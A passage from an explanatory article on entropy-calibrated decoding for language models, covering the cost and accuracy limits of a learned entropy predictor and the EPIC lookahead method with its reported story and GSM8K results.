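The predictor is an auxiliary model that takes the text so far and a candidate token, and estimates the main model's uncertainty over everything that follows. It resembles the value model in reinforcement learning, but predicts entropy instead of reward.

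Cao and colleagues call their procedure impractical and did not build it. It needs a separate predictor for every combination of position and candidate token, so 1,000 positions and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens would require 128 million predictors.

A single network with one output for each candidate would need far fewer resources. If it read the main model's final hidden state of 8,192 numbers, one output layer would need about a billion weights, or 1.5% as many as a 70-billion-parameter model. Generating a million training examples, each based on ten continuations of 1,000 tokens, would take about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations, or 0.2% of the compute for pre-training on 20 tokens per parameter. The share would be smaller for a model pre-trained on more text.

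It is unclear whether such a predictor would be accurate enough. To guarantee a calibration error of at most 0.1 nats per token, the theorem requires a prediction error of at most 0.05 nats. If 1,000 tokens remain at 2.5 nats each, the predictor must estimate a total of 2,500 nats to within one part in 50,000. The practical requirement may be looser, because errors shared by all candidates cancel. But the predictor must also be accurate for rare tokens, which are the hardest to learn about and the most likely to cause trouble. Researchers also don't know whether prediction gets easier or harder as the main model grows.

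*Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) introduces EPIC, a method that doesn't require training a predictor. The main model generates short continuations of the leading candidates for the next token, and EPIC measures the entropy over the next four tokens. Ahmed and Singh calculate that about four candidates per token need this check. With two continuations per candidate, the model would process up to about 30 extra tokens for each token it writes. EPIC therefore saves memory but can take far more compute than a small predictor.

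EPIC matched its target entropy much more closely than top-k or top-p sampling did. An AI judge preferred EPIC's stories to those from a competing truncation method 58% of the time, and EPIC's stories were more varied. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, its accuracy was 85.4%, compared with 79.3% for always choosing the most likely token. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 82 questions, where the difference would be five answers. Ahmed and Singh don't compare models of different sizes, so their results don't show whether looking four tokens ahead is enough for larger models or much longer texts.
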